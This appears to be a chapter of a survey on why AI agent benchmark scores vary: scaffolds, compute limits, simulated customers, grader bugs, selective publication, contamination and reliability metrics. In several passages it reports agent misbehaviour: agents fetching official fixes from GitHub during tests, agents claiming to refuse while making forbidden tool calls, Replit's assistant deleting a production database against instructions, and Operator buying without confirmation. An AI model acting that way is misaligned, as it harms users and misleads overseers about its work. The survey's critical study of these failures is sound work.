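Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured how much changing the scaffold, which they call a "harness", adds to this ordinary variation. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. The three scaffolds are very different. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single command-line tool and about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, while Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens with every step.

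On the 45 hardest tasks, a median of 13% of results changed between two runs of the same agent. Changing the scaffold also changed 13% of results, and changing the model changed 26%. On a set of 445 tasks, four models averaged almost the same success rate in Claude Code as in mini-SWE-agent, with a difference of 0.2 percentage points (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2).

These results don't show that the scaffold never matters. For any one model, the larger set could usually rule out only differences of more than about five points, and many neighbouring rows on leaderboards are closer than that. Liu and Han also found two large effects, in opposite directions:

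- Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. OpenCode didn't let the model continue when a response hit the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed.
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, in two runs of each. On the larger set, the same two scaffolds were less than two points apart.

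A single run could also easily mislead. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, the three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over the two runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

Other studies report much wider gaps between scaffolds, some over 20 points. Poor connections between the scaffold and the benchmark may explain part of this. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A very large gap is therefore a reason to check for a specific fault, such as a cut-off response or a broken tool, before concluding that one scaffold is better designed.

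Scaffolds have a larger and more consistent effect on cost than on success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was under 10%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) similarly found that success rates differed by at most 8 points, while token costs differed by a factor of 40.

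Liu and Han blocked internet access for all these runs because, in their early tests with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs had fetched the official fix from GitHub. A row from an agent with internet access therefore can't be compared with one from an agent without it.

### Reasoning effort and limits

Kapoor and colleagues compared higher and lower reasoning effort for four models across HAL's benchmarks. They write in their summary that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but in their detailed results, accuracy was equal or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. If effort made no difference, slightly more than half of the comparisons should come out equal or lower by chance. The result is better evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help than that it did harm. "High" effort also meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens for the Claude models.

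The effect of reasoning effort may depend on the scaffold. On the airline board, higher effort raised Claude Opus 4.1's score from 50% to 52% in the τ-bench scaffold but lowered it from 54% to 32% in the general-purpose one. Newer models show small gains. In runs by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI passed 36 of 39 CORE-Bench tasks at low effort, then 37, 38 and 38 as effort rose to extra high.

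Rows with different effort settings may also differ in other ways. On a coding leaderboard from Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra fully solved 16.3% of the checkpoints at extra-high effort for $3.87 each, and 14.8% at medium effort for $1.33 each. The two rows used different versions of Codex, so the 1.5-point gap can't be attributed to effort alone. Snorkel AI publishes the version numbers, so readers can see this difference.

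Limits on time, memory and output favour agents that work well within them. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent eight minutes per task and a context window (the text the model can consider at once) of 20,480 tokens. When Lewis changed the scaffold to shorten old tool results and respond when the agent repeated itself or stalled, the number of fully solved tasks rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. An agent under looser limits might gain much less from the same change. Limits on steps or spending also cut off long runs, so tightening them can lower the score of an agent that works slowly but successfully.

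### Computing resources

Coding agents install software, run programs and start tests, so the computer they work on affects what they can do. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that its engineers discovered the size of this effect when their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the containers, the isolated environments in which agents work.

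The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system treated this amount as both a guarantee and a maximum, and killed any container that exceeded it even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system was more lenient. The engineers tested six settings, from strict enforcement to no maximum, using the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no maximum than with strict enforcement, a statistically significant difference.

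Raising the maximum resources to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but it didn't significantly change the success rate because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, while success rose by almost 4 because agents could use approaches that need more memory. For example, when asked to fit a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large collection of data science software. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other AI models avoid this problem by writing the mathematics from scratch.

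The 6-point gap is between extreme settings. In the moderate range, scores varied by just under 2 points. On SWE-bench, giving agents five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups are documented and matched. Its engineers also noticed that scores changed with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they didn't measure this effect.

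Terminal-Bench's maintainers used the same method to set resource limits for version 4.0. They ran tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores. They also gave every task eight hours, which leading models rarely or never use up. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or hit its output limit. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

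### The simulated customer

The model that plays the customer can affect a score more than the computer does. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, on the 375 scenarios in τ³-bench, with each of seven models playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% averaged over the four domains, from 64% to 92% on the airline scenarios, and from 59% to 89% on the retail ones. Each scenario was run only once with each customer model, so chance accounts for some of this spread, particularly on the 50 airline scenarios, but not for the 30-point gap on the 114 retail scenarios.

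Some simulated customers made mistakes that stopped the agent from succeeding. When the customer strayed from its assigned goal, for example by ending the conversation too early, the agent's success rate was about 52 points lower. The most common mistake was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful run, so it passed while doing less of the work being tested.

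*Rufus-Air* (2026) found a similar effect on τ²-bench. GLM-4.5-Air scored 57.0% on the retail scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4 as the customer and 80.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 raised the scores of all four tested models in every domain, but their order changed much less than their scores. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), which tests assistants that offer help without being asked, changing the simulated user also changed success rates a lot but kept the assistants in the same order. Rows with the same simulated customer can therefore be compared, but scores from leaderboards that use different customers shouldn't be.

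### Versions of the model, scenarios and grader

Two rows with the same model name may have used different models. While building HAL, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the model behind a name without notice. A service that resells access to many models may also send requests to compressed copies of them, which can behave differently from the originals.

Scenarios and graders change more openly. Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks and fixed 19, and users can now tell from its version number what to do with old results. A change in the first number means users must rerun the agents, because the tasks or resources have changed. A change in the second means they can keep the recorded runs but must regrade them. A change in the third leaves the scores valid. This system is sensible, but it depends on old runs being regraded correctly.

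### Runs that never reached the grader

Yangze Liu, who also worked on the scaffold study, tested that assumption in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of HAL and the τ²-bench leaderboard. Liu recalculated results from the published records without running any agents. The largest error on HAL involved the general-purpose scaffold on the airline board.

τ-bench grades a run only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a marker that closes the conversation. HAL's general-purpose scaffold works through the request, sends the customer one last message and exits. The customer usually doesn't reply with the marker, so the grader never starts and the harness records a failure. The grader had run on 98% of the runs in the τ-bench scaffold but only 51% of those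 in the general-purpose one.

Liu replayed the agents' actions in the original environment and applied τ-bench's own grading rule. The general-purpose scaffold's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 on the 41 scenarios whose reference solution reads or changes the database. Across the nine models tested in both scaffolds, the 13-point gap between the scaffolds disappeared.

Most of the gain came from the many airline scenarios that an agent can pass by doing nothing, because the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. But the same lenient rule applies to both scaffolds, and the success rate also rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on scenarios that require a change. In all 23 newly passed runs on those scenarios, the agent made the required change itself.

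The error helps explain why o4-mini ranks first in one scaffold and 24th in the other. With its low- and high-effort runs combined, o4-mini's score in the general-purpose scaffold rises from 18% to 38% on the 41 scenarios, close to its 41% in the τ-bench scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in the general-purpose scaffold rises from 52% to 60%, so the two models were probably not really tied at the top of the board.

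The correction also weakens a broader conclusion that Kapoor and colleagues drew from HAL, that general-purpose scaffolds do worse than specialised ones, because the airline board can no longer support it. The conclusion still has support from two other benchmarks, where the specialised scaffold was ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. The correction affects HAL's count of reasoning-effort comparisons too, because the airline results in the paper came from the general-purpose scaffold.

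### Doubled costs and actions the agent never took

HAL's cost column had a different fault, because the harness often counted the same tokens twice. An agent's request to a model passes through a wrapper library and then through the provider's own software. HAL's logging tool could record the request at both layers, and the harness added the two identical token counts together. Reported costs were exactly double the true cost in 70 of the 134 runs with logs and correct in 46. One airline row for Claude Opus 4.1 shows $149.98 for a run that cost $74.99.

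Because the error affected only some rows, it changes the order of the agents and distorts HAL's Pareto frontier of success rate against cost. Doubling every cost would have left the order the same.

The third fault was that HAL's records of agents' actions could include the grader's actions too, which would mislead anyone using them to study agents' behaviour. τ-bench's grader works out what the final database should contain by running the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used. The environment adds those steps to its list of actions, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but its record showed the complete correct solution.

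### Regrading old runs

τ²-bench lets people regrade saved runs when the grading code changes. Liu tested this on three sets of scenarios and found a different problem in each.

Sierra had announced the grading changes for banking and warned that old and new scores weren't comparable. No passing run in the files Liu regraded became a failure, but the new grades reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs of leaderboard entries and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. An entry that nobody had regraded would have kept its old score and might have ranked too low.

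A new release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline scenarios. The release notes listed the fixes but didn't warn that they affected comparisons. When Liu regraded four older files, 77 of 800 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places.

The telecom error was far larger. Some telecom runs use a "solo mode", in which the agent works without a simulated customer and operates the customer's phone itself. The regrading program detected this mode by checking for one exact agent name. Four files used a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt the test without the phone tools. Every replayed phone action then failed, but the program only printed warnings. The four scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17, and the program reported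 them as normal results. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirmed the cause.

### The maintainers' response and Liu's proposed checks

Liu reported the three HAL problems on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all of them, added notes dated 5 October to the leaderboard, and replied to Liu on 7 October. The notes say that some costs are too high and explain how to remove the grader's actions from the records. They also describe the general-purpose scaffold's airline scores as lower bounds that can't be compared directly with the other rows. By 3 November, HAL's maintainers hadn't recalculated the costs or changed the archived records. The maintainers of τ-bench and τ²-bench hadn't replied to Liu's reports, although another developer had proposed a fix for the telecom error.

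Liu proposes five checks that would make such errors easier to see:

- Show what share of each row's runs reached the grader. A score of 0.30 next to "51% graded" would have warned readers immediately.
- Count only the outermost log entry for each model call when calculating costs, and publish the ratio between the two ways of counting. A ratio of exactly two almost certainly means a bug.
- Label every recorded action with whoever took it: the agent, the simulated customer or the grader.
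- List the grader and scenario versions behind each score. After a regrade, publish every changed verdict, and stop the process if too many replayed tool calls return different results.
- Put a list of known errors inside the archive, where people who download the data will find it.

Most of these checks need only a few lines of code. They wouldn't catch a grader that runs on every scenario but applies a bad rule. Finding one requires reviews like those by Zhu and colleagues and others.

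Liu's evidence comes from only two leaderboards. Liu expects similar errors in others because they are built in much the same way, but nobody has surveyed them yet. Liu also thinks leaderboards are still useful as rough guides despite these errors, since none of the errors changes which generation of models is stronger. The errors matter more to readers who are choosing between scaffolds or looking for the cheapest agent that is good enough, and HAL publishes scaffolds and costs for those readers.

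### One scaffold, the best scaffold or the whole system

Leaderboards have three main ways of dealing with scaffolds, and each suits a different question. Running every model in one fixed scaffold shows the effect of changing only the model. This is useful to a company choosing a model for its own scaffold, if that scaffold resembles the one in the test. As CORE-Bench showed, the models may rank in a different order in another scaffold.

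A leaderboard can instead use the best available scaffold for each model, which shows what the model can do with good support. The HAL team began considering this after the CORE-Bench result. They suspected that Anthropic's newer models were better suited to Claude Code, perhaps because developers can train models to work with their own scaffolds. But in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex did better than METR's own general scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

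Choosing the best scaffold also rewards developers who try more of them, for the same reason that the top score on a long leaderboard is usually too high. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 50 scenarios, the best of five equally good scaffolds will score about 58% on average. A fair comparison would try the same number of scaffolds with every model and then rerun the chosen one.

The third option is to rank whole systems, as *The Open Agent Leaderboard* does. It tests combinations of five models and five scaffolds on six benchmarks. When it launched, the top three rows all used Claude Opus 4.5:

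| Scaffold | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Solo | 73% | $8.54 |
| Claude Code | 67% | $8.03 |
| Smolagents | 66% | $4.39 |

This approach suits a buyer who will use the product as it comes and doesn't need to know how much of its performance is due to the model and how much to the scaffold. But the product may soon change. According to research that Liu and Han cite, popular coding scaffolds average more than two releases a day. Across 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, the success rate with a fixed model didn't improve significantly, but token use nearly doubled. An old row may therefore still give a reasonable idea of how often the agent succeeds but badly understate its cost.

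Testing every model in several scaffolds would answer all three questions, especially if the leaderboard also repeated each run, as Liu and Han recommend. But with three scaffolds and two runs of each, every model would need six passes through the benchmark instead of one.

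## How results are published, selected and corrected

Before an agent's score is published, somebody decides which runs to count and how much evidence to release. That person may work for the company that sells the agent. Whether outsiders can check the score depends mainly on who ran the test and whether the scenarios and logs are public.

### Routes to publication

Developers announce many results themselves. Another team can try to repeat a run if the benchmark is public and the announcement describes the scaffold and settings, but outsiders usually can't if the benchmark is the developer's own. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 launch, which included a score of 73.1% on a test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and didn't explain what the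 test contained. Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, have also announced scores on internal tests.

Developers can also submit results to a leaderboard's maintainers, as they can with the Open Agent Leaderboard and Sierra's. Sierra requires recordings of the runs for a verified entry. Maintainers can use these to regrade the runs and look for leaked answers, but can't tell from them how many earlier attempts the developer discarded.

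Finally, a third party can run the tests. Kapoor and colleagues released all their HAL logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Epoch AI publishes its task definitions for several benchmarks and lets readers open the log of each run. The Center for AI Safety tests every model in the same set-up, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Third parties make mistakes too, but outsiders can find them if the logs are public, as Liu did with HAL.

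| Who ran the test | Public scenarios and logs | Hidden scenarios and logs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Outsiders can regrade and repeat the runs, but can't count discarded attempts | Outsiders have to trust the developer |
| The developer, with maintainers checking | The same, with a first check by the maintainers | Outsiders have to trust the maintainers' check |
| A third party | Outsiders can regrade and repeat the runs, and the developer usually can't choose among them | Outsiders have to trust the third party's scenarios and grading |

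### Failed runs and changed scoring rules

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined how 50 popular code repositories for testing and training AI models and agents handle runs that crash, stop early or produce output that the grader can't read. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. One repository handled failures in two ways, so there were 51 cases in total. In 31 of them, the code dropped failures without a visible count. In 11, it silently included them in the score, and in nine, it recorded them somewhere else.

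The way a leaderboard counts missing patches can change the gap between two entries. In two public entries on SWE-bench Verified that use the same version of GPT-4o, the SWE-agent scaffold returned no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless returned none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures, but by 13.3 points if the score covers only submitted patches.

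Masters and colleagues also took saved results from several benchmarks and changed only the scoring rule, without running any agents again.

| Benchmark | What they changed | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | How the harness runs or extracts answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the harness runs or extracts answers | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or an AI judge | 4.2 points |
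| τ-bench (customer service) | Checking the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | The standard for a pass | 20.9 points |

On MLE-Bench, 34.2% of submissions passed when they only had to beat the median entry, but 13.3% passed when they had to win a gold medal. This gap is expected, and it mainly shows why a pass rate should be quoted with its definition. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is more troubling, because both kinds of grader are supposed to measure whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly.

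Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each set of results. It contains:

- a record of every run, including the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results of those calls, timings, files and failures
- the scoring rules, with their versions and settings
- a list of the runs and details that each score leaves out
- a note of anything the publisher has withheld, for example for privacy or licensing reasons

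With such a record, other researchers can answer new questions without paying for new runs. For example, the safety benchmark GAP had published both agents' text and their tool calls. Masters and colleagues looked at 4,855 responses whose text GAP had labelled safe. In 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent had also made a forbidden tool call, usually while telling the user that it refused. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that rollout cards can't stop a developer from choosing a favourable measure or publishing only its best results.

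### How much benchmark papers disclose

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026) assessed whether readers could work out what researchers had run. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for its description of each of five things: the benchmark and its version, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and the types of failure. Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. Four older papers on static benchmarks, which set questions or short programming problems, averaged 0.66.

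None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models or fully identified the test environment. Some named a software package by a label such as "latest", which the maintainers can later attach to different software. The original SWE-bench paper scored 0.20, partly because it predates most of the scaffolds people now use with the benchmark.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and the comparison between static and agent benchmarks is weak. MBPP, a static programming benchmark, received full marks for cost because its paper reported the computing used for training. The SWE-bench paper also reported training costs but received zero. Giving MBPP zero too would lower the static average to 0.59. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the scaffold category, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, pulls the agent average down, but removing it from their scores would lower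 that average slightly, to 0.36.

The audit covers the papers that introduced these benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much today's leaderboards disclose. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend that leaderboard operators ask for a standard file of settings with each entry and show readers which details are missing. The harness could create this file automatically, so submitters would have almost no extra work after set-up.

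### Choosing the best of several private attempts

A developer may test many versions of an agent and publish only the highest score, which will tend to be too high, like the top score on a long leaderboard. Suppose each version would pass 60% of all scenarios like those in a 500-scenario benchmark. With one run per scenario, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing the best of k versions is:

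expected gain = c_k × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Here σ is the standard error and ρ is the correlation between the versions' scores. The factor c_k is the average highest value among k random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27.

| Versions tested | Expected best score, unrelated scores | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
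| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% | 60.9% | 60.4% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| 27 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 61.4% |

Versions of one agent usually share much of their training and attempt the same scenarios, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. This reduces the gain from publishing only the best version's score, but one or two points can still change the order near the top of a leaderboard.

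*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case that matches the last row of the table. It concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks chat models rather than agents. Visitors enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions there before releasing Llama 4. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of versions they chose not to release.

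To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those.

The leaderboard's operators disputed the conclusions. Arena's *Our response* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is within normal chance variation. But a developer who can choose between two scores will still publish the higher one. The operators also argue that any developer may test private versions, that choosing the best version gives users a better model, and that the effect of luck is small. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides had an interest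 in the outcome, since several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

As of April 2026, developers could still test several private versions of a model, but the leaderboard marked its score as preliminary until it had received enough votes after release, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. This remedy is sensible because new votes gradually outweigh the lucky ones. Most agent benchmarks have no equivalent, so a lucky score stays on the leaderboard until somebody runs the agent again.

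Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculate how many versions a developer could have tested before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. They examined 394 cases in which one model led the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tests models on fixed questions. In 391 of them, the lead wasn't significant even if the developer had tested only one version, so chance could explain it without any selective reporting. One of the remaining three leads would lose its significance if the developer had tested three or more versions.

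### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified because many tasks in the original SWE-bench had unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The original had 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of them. Three developers checked each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the reviewed tasks, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original.

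OpenAI published the reviewers' labels and warned that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the tasks came from public code. AI companies still adopted the benchmark as a standard measure of coding ability, and the best score eventually reached 80.9%.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The company had reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers checking each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of these tasks:

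- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular detail that the description didn't mention. One task would fail a correct solution unless it included a function called "get_annotation".
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests also covered two others.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, about three percentage points above the record of 80.9%.

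A benchmark is contaminated when a model's training data includes the tasks or their answers. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its staff considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. Each recalled the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks.

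This is strong evidence that the models had seen parts of the benchmark, but OpenAI didn't estimate how many points this added to any model's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been* raises the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive, because contamination can make rival models look better. But OpenAI's own models were contaminated too, and others can easily check the examples of faulty tests.

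OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation in July 2026. By then, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 34.1% of these tasks broken, while a review by AI agents and researchers found 27.4%. OpenAI estimated about 30% overall. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, an agent that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete solutions could pass. On others, the agent may have guessed a hidden requirement or remembered the answer.

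Ganhotra points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either 2026 audit. Other researchers therefore can't use them to recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone.

### Public logs or hidden tests

Public logs let outsiders find out why an agent failed. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to analyse laboratory measurements and save its results. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs, 11 because it never produced a results file and two because it got the analysis wrong, and these problems need different fixes.

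The main drawback of publishing logs is that they contain the tasks and often the solutions. Developers may then train models on them, deliberately or not, and agents with web access may find them during a test. OpenAI recommends protecting benchmark files with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unusual text that helps developers find and remove the files before training. Neither measure works if somebody copies the tasks without the password or the string.

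Hidden tests reduce this risk, but they also make mistakes harder to find. Researchers found the faults in half of τ-bench's original airline scenarios because they could read the scenarios, the policy and the grading code. Hidden tests are also expensive, since experts have to write new tasks instead of collecting them from public projects. The tests may not stay hidden from the companies whose models they test, either. Singh and colleagues note that developers who run their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every prompt those models receive. Developers can likewise collect the scenarios that an agent benchmark sends to their servers.

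A benchmark can publish some scenarios and hide others of the same kind and difficulty. Outsiders can then inspect the public scenarios for faults. If an agent does much better on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, it has probably seen the public ones before.

### Corrections and outside audits

When maintainers fix a benchmark, they can keep old and new results in separate tables, as Terminal-Bench does. But the new table starts almost empty, and somebody has to pay to rerun the agents. Older agents may never appear in it because their developers have withdrawn the models.

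Maintainers can instead leave the old results in place and publish a list of known errors. This takes less work, but outsiders need a way to report problems, and the list won't correct scores that companies have already copied into sales presentations. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) tested whether the tools in four benchmarks behaved as described. In AgentDojo, at least five of the 25 tools that change data did not. The researchers sent their findings to the maintainers of three of the benchmarks. The fourth, MM-ToolSandbox, doesn't accept outside reports.

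Outside audits can catch faults that maintainers miss. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched an auditing initiative called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. It labels benchmarks "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info". The third label is useful because it distinguishes benchmarks that nobody can check from those that have passed a review.

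Audits take a lot of skilled work. OpenAI's review of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks required at least 828 individual assessments. Audits can also miss faults. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in 2026, even though the benchmark was the product of a careful audit in 2024. A "verified" label should therefore include a date and list the faults the reviewers looked for.

Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with the results of any manual review, the requirements that the tests assume but don't state, the steps taken to prevent leaks, and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher would also give a separate score for them. The rule would also apply to companies' internal benchmarks.

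Publishing logs and tests can speed up contamination, which is a good reason to restrict access to full solutions, but much of Ganhotra's audit trail doesn't include them. A publisher can list the broken tasks by number, give a second score that excludes those tasks, and let selected auditors read the complete logs. Publishing the unstated requirements reveals part of what the tests check, but a fair task would have told the agent about them anyway.

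The value of secrecy also depends on where the tasks came from. The bugs and fixes in SWE-bench were already on GitHub, so hiding the logs could have protected very little. Publishing logs from privately written scenarios would reveal far more, so the maintainers of such a benchmark have a stronger case for showing the details only to auditors.

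## Measuring reliability separately from success

Even a correct, fully documented success rate doesn't show which requests an agent will fail, whether it will detect the failure, or how much damage it will do. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that works through websites, bought something without the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and five Princeton colleagues, uses such cases to argue that researchers should measure reliability separately from success.

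The paper divides reliability into four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries. It measures them with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a scenario all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Action mix | Whether repeated runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
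| Consistency | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same sequence |
| Consistency | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | How well success holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | How well it holds up when data formats and field names change |
| Robustness | Wording | How well it holds up when someone rephrases the request |
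| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| Predictability | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | How often the agent breaks no rules |
| Safety | Harm | How severe its violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and part of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions for general assistants, and answering them often requires browsing the web, running code or reading files. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. From τ-bench, the researchers used the 26 airline scenarios with no known errors. They used one scaffold per benchmark, ran every scenario five times and set the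 temperature to 0 where the model allowed it. They did further runs to test the effects of faults, format changes and new wording.

### Consistency

Outcome consistency depends on p, the agent's observed success rate on each scenario:

outcome consistency = average over scenarios of (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has a p of 0.8 and scores 0.36 on that scenario. Three successes out of five give 0.04. Five successes give 1, and so do five failures, because the metric measures only whether the runs agree. If 0.8 is the agent's true success rate, two new runs would have the same result 68% of the time. Doubling 0.68 and subtracting 1 also gives 0.36.

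Five runs are too few to measure consistency without bias. An agent that succeeds half the time at random has a true consistency of 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so it always scores above 0. Of the 32 equally likely outcomes, all five runs agree in 2, which scores 1. Four agree in 10, which scores 0.36, and three agree in the other 20, which scores 0.04. The agent's average score is therefore 0.2. With K runs and a success probability of p, the score exceeds the true value by 4p(1 − p)/K on average. For five runs, a reader can remove the bias from a published average C by calculating (5C − 1)/4, which turns 0.55 into about 0.44.

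The original preprint had a more serious mistake in its formula. Any scenario on which the five runs didn't all agree scored 0, so four successes in five scored the same as three. Four readers noticed the mistake independently, and Princeton University's public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, explains the correction. In the older figures on Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* page, outcome consistency ranged from 0.52 to 0.72. It now ranges from 0.58 to 0.84, although the scaffold and some of the models have also changed.

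The old figures are still informative if readers treat them as the share of scenarios in which every run had the same result. On Princeton University's board for the 26 airline scenarios, the agent with the highest success rate, 83.1%, had an old-style score of 0.77, which means that all its runs had the same result in 20 scenarios. Another agent succeeded 78.5% of the time, but all its runs had the same result in only 13 scenarios.

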